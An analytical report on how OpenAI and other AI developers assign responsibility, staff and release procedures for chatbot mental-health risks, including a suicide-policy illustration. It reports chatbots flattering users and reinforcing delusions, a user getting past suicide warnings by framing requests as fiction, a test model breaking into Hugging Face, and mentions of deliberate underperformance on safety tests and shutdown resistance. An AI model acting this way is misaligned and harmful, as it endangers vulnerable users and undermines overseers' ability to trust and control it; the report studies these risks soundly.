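The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved to work on AI reasoning in 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman on "extremely powerful models" and Scandinaro on "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Both phrases describe the catastrophic risks in the job listing, so the job apparently does not cover mental health, even though the social media post announcing it mentioned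 the subject. The post does not change anyone's duties, but a plaintiff could cite it to show that OpenAI knew of the mental-health risk by the end of 2025.

### Whether mental health meets the framework's criteria

A new head of Preparedness could have proposed adding mental health to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. One is that the risk must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

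| Criterion | What it requires | Suicide | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Met | Met |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Arguable | Largely met |
| Severe | A realistic way to reach the bar for severe harm | Arguable, if separate deaths count together | Arguable, and depends on what counts as grave injury |
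| Net new | An outcome that existing tools could not produce at that scale or cost | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Met for each death, not for the total | Usually not met |

The feedback loop between a flattering model and a paranoid user provides a causal path to harm. A harder problem is that OpenAI's framework focuses on capabilities. For weapons, OpenAI tests what a determined user could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses. But a person in crisis usually isn't trying to extract anything. The danger comes from how the ordinary version tends to reply, which tests of maximum ability would miss. Still, OpenAI considers tendencies elsewhere in the framework, including a model's tendency to underperform deliberately on safety tests.

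Developers can measure how models reply, as Transluce did, and a test of whether a model reinforces delusions comes close to testing for the harm itself. Tests of replies about suicide are less direct, because nobody knows how many deaths would follow from a given rate of bad replies. But OpenAI accepts similar uncertainty for biological weapons. It tests whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work, though it cannot say how many attacks would result. For mental health, it can at least learn from real conversations.

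Documented cases fall far short of the severity bar. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 crises and three deaths. But at ChatGPT's scale, a small effect could reach the bar without anyone noticing. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among a billion users, that rate would mean 90,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no influence. A chatbot that raised the risk by 2.5% would add 2,250 deaths, enough to count as severe harm, while one that lowered it by 2.5% would prevent as many. These figures are only illustrative, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population, but no one could tell from existing studies which of these two effects a chatbot was having.

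Whether separate deaths are added together depends partly on a framework's wording. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm does not require the deaths to happen together. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must arise from a single incident. A model that contributed to 5,000 separate suicides would not reach that threshold unless someone successfully argued that releasing the model was the incident.

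One good reason to add up these harms is that they have a common cause, which the developer can remove. Every conversation uses the same model, so one mistake in training can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. But cars and alcohol would also pass a test based on total harm, and OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A fair total would also have to subtract the deaths that chatbots prevent. Adding up the harms seems right when a company is deciding how much money and staff to give the problem. It is a weaker reason to apply these rules, which exist mainly for dangers that a company must identify before they cause harm.

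OpenAI's baseline is what people could do with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost. Suicide and delusions are not new, but no tool of that time could agree with millions of people's private fears at any hour for almost nothing. The difference is not absolute, since Replika's users were already relying on their companions in 2020, but those companions had far fewer users and were much less fluent.

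Mental-health harm fits the other requirements better than the one that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Death is irreversible, but the harm at issue is thousands of deaths, and if they accumulate over months, the developer can change the model after the first few. Delusions also often respond to treatment. But the developer can only act early if someone is counting the first cases. Five months passed between the first emails about ChatGPT's strange conversations and OpenAI's switch to a default model that challenged delusions more.

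OpenAI therefore has defensible grounds for leaving mental health out of its tracked categories. The drawback is that tracked risks receive resources that other risks may not. After finding that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Constantin reported that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The framework does not require OpenAI to commit resources on that scale to protect users in crisis.

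OpenAI could take a middle course by making mental health a research category, meaning an area that does not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It commits to developing threat models and tests for these areas and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The April 2025 version of the framework lists five research categories, including nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Mental health is not one of them, and OpenAI instead mentions its research on emotional well-being in a passage explaining why persuasion lies outside the framework.

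The rewrite announced in August 2026 gives the company an opportunity to reconsider, but it was prompted by cybersecurity events. These were the Astra finding and an incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI rated Astra on 1 September, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach under headings about sealed test environments, alignment, monitoring and misuse.

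### From the Safety Advisory Group to the board

For tracked risks, OpenAI has a written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes how harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads these reports and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or advise stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

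The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information from management, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group is less independent than its place in this procedure might suggest. Management appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and the board's committee gets much of its information from the managers it oversees.

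Even so, a similar procedure would help people who work on mental health, because it forces management to respond. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. After the April 2025 update, such a record would have shown who considered the Model Behavior team's warning and why they released HH anyway. It would also have been useful evidence in court, though it could have favoured either side.

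Under the current rules, a sycophantic model could pass through the procedure without anyone raising the issue of sycophancy. The advisory group assesses risk in the tracked areas, so neither report has to cover how the model treats someone with delusions. The group reviews every new frontier model, but it normally reviews an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI published these rules on 15 April 2025 and released HH ten days later. HH's most serious change was to ChatGPT's manner, so the rules probably didn't require the group to review it.

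### Who held the work in practice

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products as chief executive of Applications, was also leading its mental-health initiative in late 2025, according to *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). It was her first task under Altman. Simo, who had previously worked at Meta, criticised that company for failing to foresee the risks of its products. She could order changes to ChatGPT, whereas researchers could only recommend them. But an executive in her position also suffers if the product loses users, and the goal of 5% more daily users dates from the same autumn.

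Andrea Vallone's Model Policy team was responsible for the research. When news of her departure came out in November 2025, Wired wrote that the team would report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, until OpenAI found a replacement. The Decoder credits Vallone with contributing to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, so her team both wrote rules for models and influenced their development.

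Simo and Heidecke both gave up their posts in July 2026, so in well under a year OpenAI had lost all three of the people most closely associated with its mental-health work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was dividing much of Simo's role between its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, while the finance chief, Sarah Friar, took on some of it. Dividing a role this way can easily leave a cross-company project with no one responsible for it, especially if the project brings in no revenue.

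When Heidecke left, OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams. Stan reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists others who left around the same time, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who left as head of ethics after less than a year. It also lists Joshua Achiam, whose Mission Alignment team OpenAI had dissolved that February, according to Gizmodo.

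In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed and had leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

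Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, but they differ on whether those leaders still make up a team. If the leaders do not, OpenAI may have no one below Jain who considers catastrophic risks together. The disagreement matters little for mental health, which the spokesperson did not list among the subjects.

The merger with research could matter more. Sycophancy comes largely from training, so the people who train the model are best placed to reduce it. Safety staff who work beside them can object to a choice of training data months before there is a finished model to test. But a vice-president who answers for both research progress and safety may settle disagreements between the two before anyone above her hears of them. An independent safety department would avoid that, but independence alone would not have stopped HH, because the people deciding on the release heard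 the Model Behavior team's objection and overrode it.

### How other developers divide the work

Other large developers also keep their rules for catastrophic risk separate from their work on users in distress. Google DeepMind comes closest to connecting the two. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The framework scales precautions to the severity of the risk (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company added further thresholds in some areas, called tracked capability levels.

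OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It calls its approach "exploratory" and has not set graded risk levels for manipulation, as it has for cyberattacks. The company thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. That is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which become visible only when many accounts act together, but less so for delusions, because simulated conversations can show before release whether a model goes along with them.

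Both companies focus mainly on people who use a model to manipulate others. When a chatbot reinforces a delusion, there may be no such person, so a rule about misuse would not obviously apply. In the lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas's death, for example, his father alleges that Gemini itself drew his son into delusions. The tests could still be useful, because a model that can shift a stranger's beliefs over a long conversation can presumably do so whether or not anybody intends it.

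Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, focuses on catastrophic risks such as weapons. The company has said that its Safeguards team leads the work on how Claude handles emotional conversations. That team also enforces the rules against misuse, so it can use what it learns from live conversations to set requirements for the next model. Vallone joined the company's alignment team, so Anthropic too has mental-health specialists on at least two teams.

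Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in early 2025, focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI says in a footnote that it drew on this document for its own five criteria, which may explain why both companies' rules suit sudden disasters better than gradual harm. Decisions about how Meta's chatbots treat vulnerable users have involved many departments. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal guidelines that allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had all approved the guidelines, and each could have assumed that someone else had considered the risk to children. Meta removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them.

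In October 2024, as Megan Garcia sued it, Character.AI said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. These roles are standard at companies that host user-written material, and they suit the task of removing characters that break the rules. They are less suited to addressing harm that may come from a user's attachment to a character, even when the character follows the rules. At a company whose product is companionship, reducing emotional reliance means changing the business, and only top management can decide to do that.

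### A single owner or shared responsibility

A company has good reasons to leave the work with product teams. They know their features best and make decisions about them daily, while a central team may hear of a change only when it is nearly finished. Once a company makes somebody responsible for users' mental health, other employees may also feel free to stop thinking about it. A central team is also likely to be small. OpenAI wanted a small team even for catastrophic risks, which the framework covers.

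The main weakness of sharing the work is that chatbot harms often come from combinations of features. The plaintiffs in the California cases blame features such as memory and flattery, which are each fairly harmless alone and could belong to different teams. A memory team can show that its feature works and that users like it. The danger is that the model remembers a delusion and warmly brings it up the next day. No product team has reason to test for that, so somebody has to look at the whole conversation.

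Shared responsibility also makes it easy for a proposal to lapse, as the researchers' idea of nudging users to take breaks did in 2025. If one executive had been accountable for the risk, the researchers would have known whom to tell, and that executive would have needed a reason to refuse. Some state officials want developers to name accountable executives for much the same reason.

Making one person responsible for mental-health risk also creates problems. Someone who also runs the product, as Simo did, has to weigh safety against growth. Product managers may treat advice as optional if it comes from the head of a safety department. The work may also stall when the responsible person leaves. Written procedures protect against this better than choosing a good person does. The Preparedness Framework remained in force after Madry moved to other work because it specifies which reports staff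 must write and who must read them, regardless of who is in charge.

The best arrangement is probably to make one executive responsible for mental-health risk across all products, with specialists inside the teams that train the model and design its features. That executive should not also be responsible for user numbers. They would need the power to hold a release until the chief executive overrules them in writing, and a way to report directly to the board's safety committee when that happens. OpenAI already has most of these procedures for weapons and cyberattacks, and could apply them to mental health without first deciding whether chatbots have harmed thousands of people.

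## Staffing the work with clinicians, researchers and advisers

An executive responsible for mental-health risk needs staff who can recognise it, and few people have all the necessary training. A psychiatrist knows how mania develops but probably not how to test a language model. An engineer can run thousands of test conversations overnight but may not notice which replies would worry a psychiatrist.

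### What each profession contributes

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him threats through the television. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists know that arguing with a delusion rarely changes the person's mind and that agreeing may strengthen the delusion, so they usually respond to the fear without endorsing the belief. They also know which details suggest an emergency, such as several nights without sleep. But in a clinic they can watch the patient's face, phone a relative and book another appointment. A chatbot rule applies to everyone who types something similar, including novelists and people who are joking.

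Suicide prevention is a separate specialty. Its practitioners know, for example, that asking people directly about suicidal thoughts does not plant the idea, though many laypeople fear it does. A developer unaware of this might train its model to avoid the subject, or to recite a phone number and change the topic. People who have worked on crisis lines also know what happens after a referral, including why some callers hang up.

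Specialists in child development consider how a 13-year-old would take the same reply, since a child may read a chatbot's affection more literally than an adult does. Google DeepMind called knowledge of child development particularly important in its advertisement for an AI safety role, *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist* (2026).

Policy writers turn such advice into rules that different people will apply in the same way. "Be supportive without feeding the delusion" is too vague, so they have to define what counts as feeding a delusion and give examples of responses that do and don't. OpenAI calls these guides taxonomies. In an autumn 2025 job advertisement, *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, Anthropic looks for experience in writing "psychometrically valid definitions for emerging phenomena", meaning definitions that measure what they are supposed to measure. Emotional reliance on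 a chatbot is an example of such a phenomenon, because psychiatry has no established diagnosis for a policy writer to use.

Specialists in machine-learning evaluation build tests from these rules. Clinicians cannot read every reply, so the evaluators often use a second model to grade the replies, then check its grades against the clinicians'.

Safety teams need data scientists because the most serious conversations are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy, so only about one positive result in a hundred would be correct. A team that doesn't understand this may overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms, or set the threshold so high that it misses people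 in danger.

Trust and safety staff, who enforce a platform's rules, run the daily operation. They train reviewers, check that different reviewers would reach the same decision, and make sure someone is on duty at night. Lawyers advise on what the company may store and whom it may tell about a user in crisis. Some jobs combine several of these skills. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, User Well-being*, to turn clinical guidance, internal data and legal or engineering constraints into changes in how the company detects and responds to distress.

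### Clinicians on the staff

A developer can employ clinicians, pay outside ones to write and grade examples, or convene an advisory council. Clinicians on staff usually have the most access, which can include unreleased models, internal test results and, where the company's privacy rules allow, users' conversations. They report to a manager in safety, policy or product, and can stop a release only if the company has given them that power.

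OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, which summarises the New York Times investigation. The following month it released HH despite the Model Behavior team's doubts, so employing the right people was not enough. Anthropic's policy manager has considerable influence over the rules through drafting policies, designing tests and reviewing flagged content, but the role's duties do not include approving a model for release.

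Employees also have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic and Google both offer equity with the posts described here, so an employee who argues for a less engaging chatbot may own shares that gain value when more people use it. Their judgement is still useful, but this conflict of interest is a reason to seek outside opinions as well.

### OpenAI's physician network

In August 2025 OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians across over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. Two months later it described a Global Physician Network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. The two figures seem to count different groups, since OpenAI had already used 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries to build HealthBench, a general medical test it published in May 2025. A paediatrician, Rebecca Soskin Hicks,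 leads the network.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the mental-health work that OpenAI reported in October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult prompts, some rated or analysed the models' replies, and others advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models.

Clinicians doing this work see the prompts and replies the company provides. They may not see the user's earlier conversations, and they almost never learn what the user did next. They report to the staff running the project, and OpenAI does not mention any power for them to delay a release. They have influence before that point, because a developer can train a model on replies they write and use their ratings to judge the next model.

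Clinicians also disagree with one another. OpenAI found that they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance, which varies with the share of replies they label undesirable. If two clinicians each labelled half the replies undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 77% would be roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. If each labelled one reply in five undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. Because experts disagree, an employee of the developer has to decide which expert view becomes the rule, and should record why.

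### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. They would meet regularly to discuss matters such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This rightly keeps the company from blaming its advisers for a bad decision, but it also means that they have no veto.

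The council began with eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital;
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI;
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies online technology and mental health;
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who designs digital games for mental health;
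- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety;
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who led a large health foundation in California.

Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology, was among the original members but is not on the later list.

The members of OpenAI's wellness council know a lot about children and digital technology. But Ars Technica noted at the time, in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, that none of them specialised in preventing suicide, even though the lawsuit that had drawn most attention to the company was about suicide. The gap matters less if the physician network fills it, and OpenAI lists crisis intervention among the fields its clinicians cover. However, a council is meant to question product plans, and clinicians who grade replies are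 poorly placed to do that.

OpenAI decides how much the council members see. At their first session, they met the teams they would advise and heard about current work. OpenAI had already consulted some of them individually about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It credits them with shaping the tone of the messages to parents. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was working with the council and the physician network on the trusted contact feature.

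### Crisis-support organisations

Organisations that run or catalogue helplines also help developers. Outside the United States and Britain, ChatGPT refers suicidal users to findahelpline.com, a directory run by the New Zealand company ThroughLine. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was using ThroughLine's listings to show Claude's users local services, and working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Character.AI said in December 2024 that it was consulting teen-safety experts, including the nonprofit ConnectSafely.

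A partner like ThroughLine can tell a developer which helplines are open and what languages they work in. It learns little about the conversation that led to the referral and has no control over how the model behaves. A developer that wants to know whether users call, and whether anyone answers, has to arrange to receive that information without identifying the callers.

### What employers advertise for

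Job advertisements show what skills an employer thinks it needs and what it will pay for them, though the company may never fill the post or may change it later. The posts below include a managerial one at Anthropic, *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being*, and one at Google for a clinical specialist in mental health.

| Post | Main duties | Background sought | Base pay | Place in the company |
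|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Design Manager, Anthropic | Write policies, design tests, review flagged content | Research, clinical or trust and safety experience; advanced clinical degree preferred | $190,000 to $245,000 | Safeguards |
| Enforcement Analyst, Anthropic | Tune detectors, manage review queues, measure whether interventions work | Trust and safety work involving mental health or similar harms; data analysis | $245,000 to $285,000 | User Well-being team in Safeguards |
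| Enforcement Lead, Anthropic | Manage staff, outside reviewers and escalation | Team management and content review | $285,000 to $330,000 | User Well-being team in Safeguards |
| Clinical Specialist, Google | Develop ways to evaluate models' safety and quality in mental health | Clinical expertise and digital-health research | $150,000 to $218,000, plus bonus | Google Health |

The two posts most closely tied to clinical training pay the least. The gap between Anthropic's policy manager and its analyst may only reflect rising salaries, since it advertised the analyst's post most of a year later. But readers with clinical degrees will notice that managing a review operation pays better than deciding what a good reply is. Even the best-paid of the four posts offers only about 60% of the base salary for OpenAI's Head of Preparedness.

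None of the four has a named superior, but Anthropic's structure is visible in a job advertisement from August 2026. The company was seeking a manager to lead policy design, whose teams handle radicalisation, child safety, harmful manipulation and election integrity as well as user well-being. A warning about delusions would therefore compete with several other urgent subjects for that manager's attention before reaching anyone who could delay a model.

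The enforcement lead has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the role covers child safety, abuse and exploitation, and age checks as well as mental health. The lead coordinates the company's reports of child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. American law requires companies to report any such material they find, but imposes no comparable general duty to report a suicidal user. A manager short of reviewers will sensibly put the legally required work first, so a company that combines these subjects should set aside some staff for mental health.

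Anthropic's policy work has become more specialised. *Product Policy Manager, User Well-being*, from around June 2025, listed mental health as one of several subjects the manager might cover, alongside child safety and human exploitation. By that autumn, the policy design role focused on mental health, sycophancy, delusions and emotional attachment.

Google DeepMind wanted a psychologist or sociologist on its Responsible Development and Innovation team who could do research and use it to design guardrails for models. At Google Health, the specialist helps shape products as well as evaluating models. In an earlier version of the advertisement for that job, Google sought experience of bringing a consumer mental-health product to market. Someone with that background will understand the users better than most safety researchers do, but may have to judge the safety of a product they helped create.

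OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* lists mental health and teen safety among the main subjects of the company's Model Policy team. The job, which OpenAI was advertising in August 2026, concerns chemical and biological risks and pays $207,000 to $295,000. OpenAI also advertised for an engineer to build internal tools for its safety teams, and named mental health as one of their uses. Such tools can matter as much as another clinician, because a psychiatrist's correction does little good if it takes months to reach the training data.

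### When people leave

These posts may be hard to keep filled. Anthropic warns applicants for all three of its posts that they may see sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing material, and it offers the enforcement lead wellness support. Specialists are also so scarce that competitors hire them from one another.

Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic in January 2026 after three years at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that she would answer to Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its attitude to safety. The American Bazaar, relaying a Financial Times report, said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. If the company's competing goals made the task difficult, a capable successor would face the same difficulty.

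OpenAI's work continued without her. In February 2026 the company reported new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and the Model Policy team was still recruiting that August. Keeping measurements consistent after someone leaves is harder. OpenAI has warned that its taxonomies and tools change over time, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. When a team redefines what counts as a bad reply, someone who understands both definitions has to work out how much of any improvement is real. If that person has gone and left no notes, the company may mistake the change in definition for progress.

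Turnover higher up has added to the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Johannes Heidecke took over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024, so Saachi Jain became the third person to lead the department in about two years. The reasons for the departures vary. Fidji Simo left for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser, while an anonymous source told Axios that the wider run of executive exits was an overdue clearing out of underperformers. Each new head has to learn which earlier warnings are still unresolved.

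Chloé Bakalar's job as OpenAI's head of ethics, which she left in August 2026, was related to mental health but much broader. According to a Financial Times report reproduced in Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, it mainly concerned ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. A person familiar with the role said she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. A company spokesperson responded that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". That may be true, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI had said who was taking over her work on how people interact with AI.

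### Signs that a function exists mainly on paper

Having only one specialist is a warning sign. The work stops when that person falls ill, takes leave or resigns, and colleagues who take over may not know what the specialist had promised, or to whom. A small company may have no choice, but one with OpenAI's revenue can afford two specialists.

A team also needs money to pay clinicians and computing power to run tests, and a company's public promise is weak evidence that the team has either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune later reported that the team had never received that share. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, so a well-being budget is more credible when the company reports what it spent.

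Specialists without access to usage data depend on product staff to tell them when something is wrong. When OpenAI hired its psychiatrist, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so nobody could have given the psychiatrist a reliable count of cases. Anthropic requires its enforcement analysts to be able to query data and has them monitor its detectors, which suggests much better access. Privacy rules should limit which conversations staff can read, but clinicians should still be able to find out how often a problem occurs.

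Another sign is that the company seeks advice after deciding. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The council unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed it on the plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had, by contrast, asked its advisers what to build first for parental controls, while their answers could still change the product.

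## Setting standards for the model's replies and testing them before release

A clinician's advice helps users only once someone turns it into a rule that staff can use to train and test a model. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its staff define types of harm, start measuring them, ask outside experts to review the definitions, retrain the model or change the product, and then measure again. Defining the harm is difficult because some of the most important messages look ordinary.

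### Writing a rule for one ambiguous message

A user might write, "Help me write a letter to my sister thanking her for everything she's done for me." Nearly everyone who sends this wants a thank-you letter, and it would be absurd for the model to reply with a crisis line. But people planning suicide sometimes write goodbye letters, and this request could be for one.

A policy writer has to decide which signs would change the model's reply. Clinicians might suggest that the user has called themselves a burden, given away a pet, or talked about the future as if they won't be there. None of these proves that the user is suicidal, so the writer also has to decide how many are enough, and whether a remark from last week counts as much as one from five minutes ago. The policy must also cover what the model may discuss, because a model that has to avoid the subject of suicide can't resolve the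 doubt by asking the user directly.

The table gives one possible set of answers. It is an illustration and does not come from any company's rules.

| What the user has said before | What the model does about the letter | Crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, or that it is the sister's birthday | Writes it | None |
| That they feel like a burden and have given away their dog | Mentions what it has noticed and asks directly about suicidal thoughts before drafting anything | Offers them if the answer is yes or evasive |
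| That they want to die | Declines to write a goodbye letter, keeps talking, and asks whether they are in immediate danger | Gives them at once and suggests contacting someone they trust |
| That the letter is for a character in a novel | Helps, unless the details match the user's own life | Offers them if the details match |

Requests presented as fiction are the hardest case. OpenAI says Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to develop a fictional character. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorse suicide but will still help with creative writing when the details suggest it is about the user's own death. In the few remaining cases where models helped someone prepare to die, the request also tended to look like a practical task, such as writing farewell notes. A model trained to be useful treats a farewell note as an ordinary letter, so the policy needs examples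 in which the right response is to stop and ask.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's public standard is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A new version came out on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

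An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, added guidance on mental health. OpenAI wanted its models to respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, respond with empathy to possible delusions or mania, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. It put the guidance on real-world relationships at "root" level, which neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so these aims have probably survived the reorganisation.

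Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, relevant to the letter to the sister, on how the model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what someone wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where it can. These aims conflict in the case of the user who gave away their dog. The model should take the remark into account, but if the user made it weeks ago in a different conversation, bringing it up may startle them or reveal it to someone else who uses the same account.

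OpenAI also warns its models against paternalism. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it wants the model to raise facts or consequences that a user may have overlooked, but never to treat its own guess about what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". That favours asking the user about the letter over quietly refusing to write it. But OpenAI's example, someone who might regret an angry email, is a much easier case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for mental health, because clinicians and engineers can agree on every principle in the document and still disagree about how the model should respond in the case of the dog.

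Under OpenAI's separate, stricter principles for users under 18, the model takes extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. If a 15-year-old asked for the letter, a policy could reasonably have the model ask about suicide after a single warning sign.

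Anthropic's main public guidance for Claude is the constitution it published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict the topics Claude discusses but can't stop it from pointing someone to emergency services when a life is in danger. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Character may guide Claude better in situations nobody foresaw, but testers can't score it directly, so Anthropic's staff still have to define a good reply in particular cases.

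Neither document shows how the models behave in practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Redirecting people or supporting them

The published rules don't specify how much a model should do once it detects signs of a possible crisis. A cautious model responds kindly, gives a crisis line and goes no further. There are good reasons to stop there. A chatbot can't see the user or send anyone to the door, and if the user stops replying, it can't tell whether they feel better or are in danger. Its safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, so each further reply adds to the risk of harm. Crisis-line staff are trained and supervised. The policy is also easy to test, because a grader only has to check for the phone number.

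*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment* opposes risk avoidance, which it says developers have adopted largely to limit their own liability. It argues that a scripted referral may harm people who have no good alternative and make them less likely to seek help again. It proposes that chatbots act more like community helpers, who calm someone down and then connect them with more reliable care.

Platformer notes that a referral to a crisis line, or advice to take a break, seems better than nothing but is easy to ignore. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. Whatever a jury decides about that case, a safeguard that has not worked after a few dozen attempts is unlikely to work on the next one.

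A trial that randomly assigned people in crisis to one kind of reply or the other would be very hard to justify, so this dispute rests mostly on reasoning. The case for fuller support seems stronger when a message is ambiguous, because a direct question can reveal whether the user is in crisis. Reciting a hotline number leaves that unclear and may annoy someone who only wanted a letter. When a user is in immediate danger, the two approaches largely agree, since both would have the model urge the user to contact a person who can help. The best objection to fuller support is that models may not be reliable enough to give it, so a developer that chooses it has to test replies late in a conversation as carefully as the first.

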